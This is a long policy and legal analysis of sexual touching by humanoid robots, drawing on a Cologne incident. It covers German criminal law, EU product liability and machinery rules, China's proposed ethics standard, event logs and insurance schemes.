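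*The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024) argues that a sexual offence doesn't require the offender's own body when the statute leaves this open, because the crucial point is the penetration of the victim's body. This reasoning is convincing for penetration but less helpful for groping, and according to the chapter, each offence needs a separate answer. The German parliament could remove the doubt by adding "with the body or an object" to section 184i. This would cover robots without creating a special crime for them, and it would also cover groping with a stick.

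### Intent and negligence in four cases

Even if a statute covers objects, liability still depends on what the person intended. In German law, intent includes recognising that the contact may occur and accepting it, which lawyers call conditional intent. German courts can punish negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, only where a statute expressly allows it, and the sections on sexual harassment and insult do not. Negligently causing an injury is a crime, but a grope over clothing usually causes no injury.

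| How the contact happens | What would show intent | If nobody intended it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live teleoperation | The operator steers the robot into someone on purpose | A steering mistake, with a possible civil claim | German doubt about touching with a machine |
| Stored motion | Someone triggers the motion with a person in reach | The person stepped into range unexpectedly | The same doubt, and proof of what the person at the controls saw |
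| Instruction to an autonomous robot | The user asks for the contact or accepts that it will probably follow | The robot carried out a harmless request badly | Proof of what the user expected |
| Unprompted act | Usually nothing | Possible carelessness by the maker or user | No harassment offence without intent |

Teleoperation raises the fewest questions about who acted. As *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* explains, it doesn't matter whether a criminal's tool is mechanical or has some intelligence. The argument will be about whether the operator meant to make contact or misjudged the distance. If two people are present, a prosecutor must also prove who had the remote, although someone who encourages the operator may be an accomplice. Section 184i provides for a harsher sentence when several people commit the offence together. Mitsch points out that,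 on the view that offenders must use their own bodies, each of them has to touch the victim. Two people who share the controls of one robot would not meet that condition.

Intent has to exist when someone triggers a stored motion, not when someone records it. An accident can also turn into an offence. In the English case *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, possibly by mistake, and left it there after the policeman told him to move. The court upheld his conviction for assault because the contact was still going on when he decided not to end it. Similarly, an owner whose robot bumps into someone by accident may commit an offence if he then starts a thrusting motion against her, or lets the robot carry on when he could stop it.

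This is relevant to the Cologne owner's account of a swerve. Even if the collision was an accident, investigators would have to find out what caused the sexual movements that longer videos appear to show, and whether the robot touched the girl while making them.

A person who gives an autonomous robot an openly sexual instruction is again using it as a tool. "Hug everyone in the queue" is a harder case, because the user has asked for contact but perhaps not sexual contact. The robot's history is then important evidence. If it made obscene movements during hugs on earlier evenings and the user laughed, a court could infer that he expected them this time and accepted them.

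The largest gap in legal responsibility arises when a robot acts unprompted. Marco Gercke, director of the Cybercrime Research Institute, told Freund that such behaviour might count as sexual harassment if the robot was programmed for it, but that an autonomous act is more complex. He thinks the law was not made for this case and needs to develop. Rostalski thinks the law is already prepared for autonomous robots. She told Süddeutsche Zeitung that people must expect artificial intelligence to do unforeseen things, so negligence at least could apply. Negligence is a good basis for a civil claim, but Gercke has the stronger case in criminal law, because it is hard to see which German offence would cover a careless owner whose robot groped someone without injuring her.

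Prosecuting the manufacturer would be no easier. According to *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, a prosecutor has to prove what caused the harm, how much care the programmers owed and, if the robot learns, what they could have foreseen. The chapter suggests that merely exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable robot could be treated as criminally negligent when such robots first go on sale, but it favours strict licensing and civil compensation in the long run. It also describes Thomas Weigend's proposal to hold a company criminally liable for harm by a robot if people acting for the company were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the machine. A company that ignored ten complaints about the same robot groping people would be a good candidate for prosecution under this proposal, but the legislature would also have to create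 a groping offence that can be committed through negligence.

The person touched may need to defend herself long before a court can act. German self-defence law has no proportionality test, so she may break an expensive robot to stop an unlawful attack. The chapter discusses whether such an attack has to come from a human. If someone is steering the robot, the attack does come from a human. If nobody is steering it, section 228 of the German civil code lets people damage a thing that endangers them, provided the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. She can't tell which rule applies while the robot is holding her, but pushing it over to get free would probably be lawful under either.

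### When a missing safeguard is a defect

Lintvedt and Sandvik (2025), in *Robots*, find no specific regulation of how people and robots interact outside industrial settings, so lawyers have to combine rules on product safety, consumer protection, data protection and liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may soon be the most useful of these for someone seeking compensation from a manufacturer. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the Cologne robot still falls under the rules based on the 1985 directive.

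Under the new directive, a manufacturer must pay for certain kinds of harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Any natural person who suffers such harm can claim compensation, including a bystander who never bought or used the robot. Software counts as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, for example because it failed to supply a necessary security update.

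A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use, the safety and cybersecurity rules that apply to it, and how it may change as it learns. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so one manufacturer's new keep-out limit would not by itself make rival robots defective.

A care robot that goes on washing a resident after she says "stop" is a clear case of a defective product. A cheap robot that never had a keep-out limit and whose owner steers it into a stranger is harder to judge. The manufacturer could argue that a kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone stabs a person with it, and neither is the robot. That comparison is weakened by the fact that a robot with a distance sensor can slow down near people, and it gets weaker as the safeguard gets cheaper and the misuse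 better known. After the publicity about Cologne, manufacturers can hardly call groping unforeseeable. A court might still decide that nobody was entitled to expect a limit that no safety standard required.

If an intruder exploits a security defect to make the robot touch someone, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the intruder. If an owner removes a working safeguard, the manufacturer can argue that the robot was not defective when sold. A claimant might answer that the safeguard was too easy to remove.

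A claimant who proves a defect must also have suffered a kind of harm that the directive covers, which includes "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. A woman who develops post-traumatic stress disorder after a robot gropes her can therefore claim, but one who feels frightened and humiliated for a week may receive nothing, even though the robot wronged her too. Under German civil law, a court can also award money for a violation of sexual self-determination, but the claimant would usually have to prove that somebody was at fault. If that person is a minor, parents who failed to supervise their child properly may also have to pay.

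If a robot's manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU is also liable, so a claimant may not have to sue a company outside the EU. If there is no importer or representative, the firm that stored and shipped the robot may be liable. A shop can become liable if the claimant asks it to name one of these companies or its own supplier and it doesn't do so within a month.

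The directive also helps the claimant when only the manufacturer has the evidence. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, but must protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect when the robot's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

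### Levy's compulsory insurance

Levy would rather keep most such cases out of court. He expects robot accidents to overwhelm the courts and thinks it will often be extremely difficult to establish liability for what an autonomous robot did. He cites a 2016 study for the European Parliament, which warned that under a special regime for autonomous robots, an expert might have to determine a machine's capabilities before each lawsuit. The study also says damage may result from user error. Levy objects that in a sexual case, looking for user error could mean blaming the woman.

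Levy proposes requiring every owner to insure their robot under a no-fault scheme. If a robot forced itself on a woman after she said no, its insurer would compensate her without her having to prove that anyone was careless. Technology would be used to check that each robot is insured. Safer models would have lower premiums, so Levy expects owners to prefer them and the manufacturers of unsafe robots to lose sales.

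The scheme would help someone in the Cologne girl's position. She would have to show that the robot touched her, but would not have to wait while experts argued about who had steered it.

The financial incentive is much less convincing. If one robot in 10,000 leads to a claim each year and the average payment is €20,000, the expected cost is €2 per robot per year. Few buyers would choose a different model to save at most €2 a year, and a manufacturer would not recover the €50 cost of a safeguard through lower premiums. Insurers would pay even less if many of the people touched never made a claim.

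Levy treats sexual misconduct by a robot as an accident unless a human clearly caused it on purpose. That exception would deny compensation to some of the people who most need it, or delay payment until investigators had determined intent. A better scheme would pay the victim first and let the insurer recover the money from anyone who deliberately used the robot to commit the assault. Without that recovery, other policyholders would pay for an owner's deliberate assault.

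Even prompt payment doesn't do everything a conviction does. *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* explains that criminal law also reassures victims that somebody wronged them, and that they did not make a mistake or have bad luck. Compensating an assault as an accident implies that it was bad luck. The chapter considers whether a formal trial of the robot could comfort victims instead, but concedes that the public might see a trial without real punishment as pointless or even a travesty. No-fault insurance is therefore most useful for unprompted acts, where there may be nobody to convict. An owner who uses a robot to grope people should be prosecuted as well as made to pay.

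### What an event log can prove

Most of these rules depend on who or what moved the robot. Police in Cologne say it could be decisive whether the robot's companions steered it, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Sexuelle Belästigung durch Roboter?*. The place where the alleged act happened is under police video surveillance, but cameras don't record the commands that caused a robot's movements. An event log could identify those commands if it held enough information to answer five questions in order.

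1. Did the joints follow their commands? The log needs both the commanded and the measured positions. A large difference points to a fall, a push or a mechanical fault.
2. Which part of the system issued the command? It could be the remote control, a stored motion, the planner or the software that keeps the robot balanced.
3. Which account or device started it, and when?
4. What data did the robot have about nearby people? The log needs the estimated distances and any warnings or blocked movements.
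5. Which software was running, and had anyone changed it?

Suppose an owner says that his robot swerved and hit someone by accident. These two imaginary logs would lead to different conclusions:

| Time | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds before contact | Phone 1 steers the robot forward | Phone 1 steers the robot forward |
| 0.8 seconds before | Avoidance software turns the robot left | Phone 1 turns the robot left, towards a detected person |
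| Contact | Force on the robot's hip | Force on the robot's hip |
| 0.5 seconds after | Balance software steps back | Phone 1 triggers a stored thrusting motion |

Log A supports the owner's account and Log B contradicts it. Neither shows who was holding the phone or whether that person was looking at the robot, so investigators would still need witnesses and video. They would also have to match the robot's clock to the cameras', because an error of two seconds could reverse the apparent order of events.

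Recording all this takes little space. A robot with 30 joints that stores three four-byte values per joint 50 times a second produces about 65 megabytes an hour. The log belongs on the separate safety processor. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that investigators can detect altered or missing entries.

The event data recorders in new cars in the EU are only a partial model for a robot's log, because they save a few seconds around a crash and don't identify the driver. The log would need to link commands to accounts and cover the minutes before the contact, to show whether someone had been steering the robot towards people.

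That makes the log intrusive. In a care home, it would show when a robot washed each resident, which parts of their body it touched and when they refused. Storing distances and body regions instead of video would reveal less, but investigators could not check whether the software had mistaken one resident for another. The robot could delete ordinary entries after a few days and keep those around a stop command, a blocked movement or contact with a protected region. However, it would lose the record of any contact it had failed to recognise, and people often report sexual offences weeks later. Keeping all entries longer would help them but reduce everyone else's privacy.

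Access to the robot's log should depend on what each reader needs. A person the robot has touched should be able to get the entries about that contact, without information about other people. Police and courts could obtain more through a legal order. An insurer needs to know whether contact occurred but doesn't need a resident's washing preferences. The manufacturer needs fault data for repairs, but it may also be the defendant, so it should not be the only party able to decode the log.

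If a robot keeps no log, doubt about who controlled it benefits the accused in a criminal trial. In a product liability case, a court can order a company to disclose only evidence the company has, although the court may ease the claimant's burden of proof. A manufacturer that fears what a log would reveal therefore has little reason to include a log unless the law requires it.

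## Binding every manufacturer

A keep-out limit and an event log cost money, so a manufacturer that adds them voluntarily is at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. A legal requirement removes that disadvantage. In December 2026, China's government proposed one that specifically covers intimate contact by robots.

### China's proposal

On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan to develop a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. The state news agency Xinhua summarised it. Its reporters 周 and 张, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, list these requirements among others:

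- The user must actively confirm intimate physical interaction.
- The user must be able to switch off the robot's emotional mode with one touch.
- While it is on, the robot must keep reminding people that it is a robot.
- It must not offer excessive emotional companionship or lead users to depend on it emotionally.
- It must have a unique identifier that nobody can alter.

None of this binds anyone yet. The ministry asked for opinions on starting the project, not on a finished text, according to unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026). People could comment from 3 to 9 December. The ministry proposed eight other mandatory standards for humanoids at the same time, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety. It allows 18 months to develop each standard, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). If it approved the ethics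 standard in January 2027, the text would be due in July 2028, and manufacturers would probably get more time to comply.

The manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to write it, alongside public bodies and universities, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot are also deputy chairmen of the ministry's standards committee for humanoids, according to SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026).

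Their engineers know what a robot can do and what it costs, so they can keep the drafters from demanding something nobody can build. Manufacturers also have a reason to prefer cheap requirements. A confirmation prompt on a screen costs almost nothing, while a keep-out limit needs sensors and a separate processor. UBTech also sells the kind of product that the standard would restrict. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) reports that UBTech unveiled lifelike companions with silicone skin in June 2026, with premium versions priced at about $137,000. Care-home residents and victims of sexual violence should have representatives in the drafting group too.

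In Xinhua's summary, the one-touch control switches off the robot's emotional mode, which presumably means affectionate speech and behaviour. A robot could leave that mode and still have its hand on someone. The control is nevertheless easy to mistake for an emergency stop, and TechRadar's *China proposes limits on 'excessive emotional companionship' for robots* calls it an off switch for "intimate" interactions in its headline.

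Two of the planned privacy rules could make a touch safeguard harder to build. One requires automatic protection in private settings. If that means switching off the cameras in a bathroom, a washing robot would lose its map of the resident's body. The other requires the robot to delete data within set time limits, which could destroy an event log before someone reports an assault. ABC Color reports that the package also includes a standard on record systems, which could set a separate retention period for safety records.

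The science ministry had published its own ethical guidelines for robot research and development earlier in 2026. According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, developers should make sure that people can always stop a robot, and should assess the particular risks to children, older people and people with disabilities. For highly autonomous robots, they should also define when a human must confirm an action. It would be natural to require confirmation before intimate contact, although the article doesn't mention touch.

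### Whose confirmation counts

According to Xinhua's summary, the standard requires confirmation from the 用户, which Global Times (2026) translates as "user", the word's ordinary meaning. ABC Color writes that "the person" must confirm, and Eastern Eye mentions "clear and explicit consent" without specifying whose. Readers of either could easily believe that the standard would protect everyone, not only users.

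The girl in Cologne was a bystander, so requiring the robot's owner to confirm contact would not have protected her. The manufacturer of a remote-controlled robot might even argue that the operator confirms the contact by pushing the control stick.

The drafters could define "user" as anyone who interacts with the robot, but most of the surrounding requirements seem meant for people who spend a lot of time with one. Limits on companionship and a switch for the emotional mode, for example, protect against emotional dependence, which a stranger in the street is unlikely to develop.

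Even on the narrow reading, the requirement would protect an owner whose companion robot started intimate contact unasked. It would also protect a care-home resident if the standard treats the resident, not the care home, as the user. To protect strangers, the drafters would have to specify that only the person touched can give confirmation.

They would also have to list the protected regions of the body. Otherwise, one manufacturer might decide that "intimate physical interaction" includes hugs, and another that it covers only functions sold for sex. The rule has to apply to remote control and stored motions as well as spoken requests, or a company could comply by adding a question to the voice assistant while leaving joystick commands unchecked.

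### What an identifier can do

China is already building a system for the identifier. In May 2026, the industry ministry's standards committee launched a platform that gives each humanoid a 29-digit code for its country, company, product and serial number, and tracks it from manufacture to scrapping. ITHome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026) reports that the platform covered more than 100 companies and 28,000 humanoids by then. In November, the ministry published a draft measure that would require codes on every kind of robot, including industrial ones.

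The coding standard is formally voluntary, but ITHome explains that it becomes binding in effect once an official measure requires companies to follow it. A government could make a voluntary standard on robotic touch compulsory in the same way, without writing the technical details itself.

An identifier works like the chassis number on a car. Police who seize a robot could use it to find out who made the robot, which version it is and perhaps who first bought it. A manufacturer could use the codes to find the robots affected by a recall. The identifier is less useful to the person touched if the robot leaves before the police arrive, because she is unlikely to read a small plate on its back. Many drones in the United States and the EU broadcast an identification signal that nearby phones can receive, and robots in public places could do the same. The signal should be off inside a home, since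 it would help outsiders work out who owns an expensive robot.

The code identifies the machine, not the source of its commands, so investigators would still need the event log.

### How a requirement reaches a robot

A rule on paper has to pass through several stages before it changes what a robot does.

1. **Legal text.** Lawmakers set the aim and decide who is responsible for meeting it. For example, a robot must not touch a protected region unless the person touched has confirmed.
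2. **Technical standard.** Engineers turn the aim into things a laboratory can measure, such as letting go within one second, and describe how to test them.
3. **Conformity assessment.** Before sale, the manufacturer or an independent body shows that the model meets the requirements.
4. **Market surveillance.** Public authorities buy samples, test them and follow up complaints.
5. **Recall.** If a model fails, the authorities can order a repair, stop sales or have the manufacturer take back robots already sold.

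A Chinese mandatory standard combines the first two stages, because the law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that don't meet it. The EU usually separates them by setting broad safety requirements in law and leaving European standards bodies to write the details. A product that follows a standard the EU has officially recognised, called a harmonised standard, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

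If a stage is missing, the others are much less effective. Without a test method, each company decides for itself what counts as confirmation. Without surveillance, a company can submit a carefully built prototype for assessment and later sell a cheaper model under the same name.

### What European law would require

Four EU laws could apply to a humanoid like the one in Cologne. None of them expressly requires a safeguard against sexual touching.

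| Law | Main date for robots | Main concern | What it offers here |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | In force for sales since 13 December 2024 | Safety of consumer products | A general duty that an authority could interpret broadly |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Hazards from machines | A requirement about psychological stress |
| AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Different dates for different duties | Prohibited and high-risk uses of AI | Very little for touch |
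| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | Security of connected products | Protection of an existing safeguard against intruders |

The **Machinery Regulation** comes closest. It applies from 20 January 2027 (EU-OSHA, 2025). From then on, a manufacturer must show that a machine meets the essential safety requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE marking, the symbol of compliance with EU law. Machines placed on the market before that date must comply with the older 2006 directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

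One of the new essential requirements, on moving parts, obliges manufacturers to prevent both contact that leads to hazardous situations and psychological stress from interacting with the machine, in ways suited to people sharing a space with it. Manufacturers must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Together, these duties support an argument for a keep-out limit, because being groped by a robot is distressing and such misuse is foreseeable after the publicity about Cologne.

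A manufacturer could dispute this argument. The regulation defines foreseeable misuse as something that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", which safety engineers usually take to mean carelessness, curiosity or taking shortcuts. The manufacturer could say that it has to plan for people who misread the instructions but not for people who commit crimes. It could also say that the passage on stress was meant for workers beside a factory robot. An authority might win this dispute, but the current regulation does not clearly require companies to build the safeguard.

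The regulation may not cover every humanoid sold for the home, because it excludes some electrical household appliances. A consumer robot outside it would fall under the General Product Safety Regulation, which imposes a broader duty to sell only safe products. That regulation has no specific requirement about touch either, though its introductory text mentions mental health, which helps.

Conformity assessment can give manufacturers a financial reason to leave out a safeguard. Baker McKenzie explains that "high-risk" machinery may need an independent assessment, while manufacturers of lower-risk machines can assess their own. The high-risk list includes machines with safety functions that rely on machine learning and behaviour that evolves by itself. A company that adds a learned person detector to keep the robot's hands away from people may therefore need an outside assessor, while a competitor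 without one avoids the expense. Lawyers can argue that a detector that stops learning before sale doesn't belong on the list. It would be better for official guidance to settle the question, so that no company saves money by omitting the detector.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says that until harmonised standards are published, manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. This helps a little, because as more robots use speed filters near people, a company will find it harder to explain why its own robot has none.

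The **AI Act** has become less relevant to robots. An AI system that detects people and stops a machine could have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended both laws to avoid this overlap. It moved machinery into another section of the AI Act's annex, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. As a result, the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to machinery.

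*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the European Commission to adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules issued under an existing law. These could require manufacturers to test how well their robots detect children, wheelchair users and people in long coats. They are less suitable for a completely new rule on consent, because the EU treaties limit them to non-essential matters. Parliament and the member states would probably have to add that rule.

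According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment also prohibits AI systems that generate intimate material without consent or child sexual abuse material. This ban would not apply to a robot that gropes a girl while its owner films her, because the robot does not generate an image with AI.

Once its main duties apply, the **Cyber Resilience Act** will require manufacturers of connected products to protect them against unauthorised access, repair weaknesses and supply security updates. A manufacturer would then find it hard to defend a flaw that lets strangers control a robot over Bluetooth. Since September 2026, manufacturers have already had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

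But the Act requires a product's programs and commands to be protected against changes "not authorised by the user", and an owner who removes a keep-out limit has authorised the change. The word "user" causes the same problem in the Chinese proposal, since both texts are written as if the person who needs protection controls the product.

HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* reports the Chinese ministry's claim that no foreign government or international organisation has a comparable standard. The European texts support this claim with respect to intimate touch.

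### Standards still in preparation

A manufacturer cannot follow an international standard instead. ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for industrial robots that balance themselves, would not cover consumer models. ISO took on the project in 2025 and normally allows up to three years for a new standard, so the first edition may not appear until 2028.

ISO has also begun work on guidelines for designing "biomimetic" humanoids, which imitate living beings. According to ISO's listing, *Design guidelines for biomimetic humanoid agent* is a newly registered project and will not describe specific requirements in detail. The guidelines might mention consent, but a laboratory couldn't use them to fail a robot.

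Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft Chinese guideline from August 2026 sets a 2028 target for those standards, which would cover subjects including testing and safety governance. If China keeps to that plan and to the 18-month schedule for its ethics standard, it could have a tested method for confirming intimate contact before ISO has a standard for humanoids outside factories. Other countries might then copy the method, including its weak definition of whose confirmation counts.

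### The United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea

No agency in the United States has to approve an ordinary consumer robot before it goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall afterwards, but its governing law defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. Groping usually causes none of these, so the commission would have more trouble acting against a robot that gropes people than against one that pinches their fingers. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that falsely advertised its robot as unable to touch anyone, but it couldn't pursue a company on that ground if the company had made no such claim.

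State rules for robots are also unsettled. In September 2026, promoters held a fight between a human and a robot in San Francisco. California's athletic commission considered it a minor crime to hold such a fight without its approval, while the promoters said that no rule prohibited it, according to 곽 (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun. Officials and companies that disagree about whether a robot may punch a willing opponent are unlikely to have a ready answer about a robot that touches a stranger.

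The **United Kingdom** has no specific laws for walking robots either. Two researchers at Edinburgh Napier University pointed out in ScienceAlert that nothing stops anyone from taking a humanoid to the pub. They suggested banning people from operating robots while drunk or distracted, and restricting robots in confined, crowded places. Restricting where robots can go would do more to prevent non-consensual sexual acts, because a sober, attentive operator can also use a robot to grope someone. Ministers could act fairly quickly, since the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets them make new product rules without another Act of Parliament.

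According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the EU's Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland, along with the part of the 2026 amendment that changes the regulation, but not the rest of that amendment. If the EU added a touch safeguard to the regulation, a robot sold in Belfast would probably need it before one sold in Liverpool did.

**South Korea** has a more promising model, although it wasn't designed to regulate touch. Since November 2023, the country has allowed outdoor delivery and patrol robots on pavements if they hold a safety certificate, and their operators must have insurance. A government could adapt this by requiring every robot to pass the bystander tests with mannequins before it enters a public place. South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, imposes duties for uses of AI that have a high impact on people's lives or safety, but it has no rule about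 sexual contact by robots.

곽 reports that the Cologne case led some people to argue that whoever steered the robot should be punished and that designers should also have made such misuse impossible. The same article quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who wants independent government assessors to examine new AI technology and decide when a product needs outside approval. These assessors would help only if their tests included touch, which the general AI tests that companies already use mostly leave out.

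### Promises, reversals and open designs

Robot makers have already tried to prevent another kind of misuse with a pledge. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other companies pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and look for technical ways to reduce the risk. In May 2024, footage of a military exercise by China and Cambodia showed rifles mounted on four-legged robots that looked like Unitree's. Unitree denied selling robots to the Chinese military.

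The company may have kept its word even if somebody else armed its robots. The pledge doesn't bind buyers, it has no inspectors or penalties, and companies that never signed it can sell armed robots. A promise not to make robots for sexual assault would be even easier to keep, because no respectable company wants to make them. A useful promise would be to install a particular safeguard on every model and let an outsider check it.

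China's first governance guidelines for humanoids have a similar limit. Industry and legal bodies in Shanghai signed them in July 2024. Mondaq's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* lists their demands, including that manufacturers protect human dignity and train users in lawful use. Groping someone clearly violates their dignity, but the word "dignity" does not give an engineer a distance or a time limit to build to. Training users in lawful use also does not address the owner who wants to harass people.

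From 2013, the drone manufacturer DJI built software into its drones that enforced no-fly zones around places such as airports. American law never required it to do so. In January 2025, DJI replaced the zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, having made similar changes in parts of Europe in 2024. DJI argued that pilots should bear the final responsibility and that the authorities now had other tools, including the identification signals that drones broadcast.

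DJI had a reasonable case for the change, because the block could delay legitimate flights, such as those of emergency services. But the change shows how quickly a company can withdraw a voluntary safeguard, even one that had worked for years on a large share of consumer drones. A manufacturer could just as easily replace a robot's keep-out limit with the message "Person nearby. Continue?" A pilot who ignores a warning may have a good reason to fly there, but an operator has no comparable reason to put a robot's hand on a stranger. A law that requires the limit should therefore forbid updates that weaken it, and market authorities should test robots again after major updates.

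In early 2026, politicians in California, New York and Washington State proposed requiring 3D printers to block files for gun parts. As introduced, California's bill would allow shops to sell only models that the state had listed as compliant. Such a rule would bind companies that would never sign a pledge, and stop them from removing the block later.

The software has to recognise a dangerous object from its shape, which is difficult because a gun part may look much like a harmless piece of metal or plastic. Many printers also run open-source software, which anyone may read and change. Digital rights campaigners object that the bills would burden hobbyists and schools, while people determined to make guns would use other equipment.

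A list of forbidden robot motions has the first weakness, because a thrust can resemble a dance step. Lawmakers can write a clearer test for a keep-out limit, because it depends only on how close the robot comes to a person, not on what the movement means. The second weakness also applies to robots, although a usable humanoid is much harder to build than a 3D printer.

### Imports, resale and robots that predate the rule

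A rule that binds every manufacturer must also cover imported robots. In the EU, an importer must check that the manufacturer has completed the conformity assessment, and most products with a CE marking need a company or representative in the EU that authorities can contact. Customs officers can hold a shipment that appears to break the rules. They can check documents quickly, but they can't tell whether a robot lets go when someone says "stop" without testing it, so authorities would need to test a few robots of each new model in a laboratory.

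Export versions are a particular concern because so many humanoids come from China. Chinese companies made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and Global Times reports that an official expected over 100,000 for the full year. China's mandatory standards cover products sold domestically, but under its Standardization Law, the contract with the buyer determines the technical requirements for exports. A future Chinese rule on intimate contact might therefore not apply to exported robots.

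Cost partly determines whether manufacturers would leave the safeguard out. If it is mainly software, a single version for all countries is probably cheaper than testing and updating two. If it needs an extra sensor and processor costing €50 per robot, a company that exports 50,000 robots could save €2.5 million by omitting them. Importing countries can remove that option by requiring the safeguard themselves. China could also apply its standard to exports, and it has shown that it can control robots at the border.

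From 29 December 2026, exporters in China need a licence for certain legged robots because of their possible military use. The criteria include a total weight of 80 kilograms, a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour and the ability to work in extreme temperatures, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制*. Exporters must also declare the specifications of robots that come close to the thresholds but aren't subject to the controls, and customs can hold the goods while it checks doubtful information. The controls don't address touch, and a small consumer humanoid weighs far less than 80 kilograms. But officials could also ask for a robot's certificate on contact with people, since they can ask about specifications such as its jumping distance.

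Second-hand robots are harder to regulate. A shop that sells used robots has duties under EU product safety law, but a private seller mostly does not, and the buyer may never register the robot or install its updates. The manufacturer may then be unable to reach the new owner during a recall. Manufacturers could design robots that won't use their arms near people until each new owner registers. Stores and repairers could check a robot's identifier against a public list of recalled models, which does not need to include anyone's name.

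Owners who alter their robots create another gap. Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation* (2026) explains that someone whose modification creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk can become the robot's legal manufacturer, and must then carry out a full conformity assessment and attach a new CE marking. This should deter companies from removing safeguards and reselling the robots. However, the Machinery Regulation exempts private people who modify a machine for their own use, and this could include a teenager who alters his robot at home.

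Robots already on the market may be the largest group that the prohibition doesn't cover. If China's requirement took effect in mid-2029 and its manufacturers made only 100,000 humanoids a year from 2026 until then, about 350,000 robots would predate the rule. Manufacturers could add the limit through an update to robots that already have suitable sensors, and governments could require this wherever it is technically possible. Governments could bar the rest from operating in public places after a set date.

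An open-source robot may have no manufacturer in the ordinary sense. Volunteers publish the plans and programs, and someone at home buys motors and assembles the machine. The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts people who share software without commercial purposes, which is sensible because making them responsible for every copy would discourage useful research. Responsibility can fall on whoever sells a finished robot or a complete kit, even if the design was free. Market inspectors will probably never check a single robot built at home, but a rule on using robots in public would still apply to the person who built it if they used it there.
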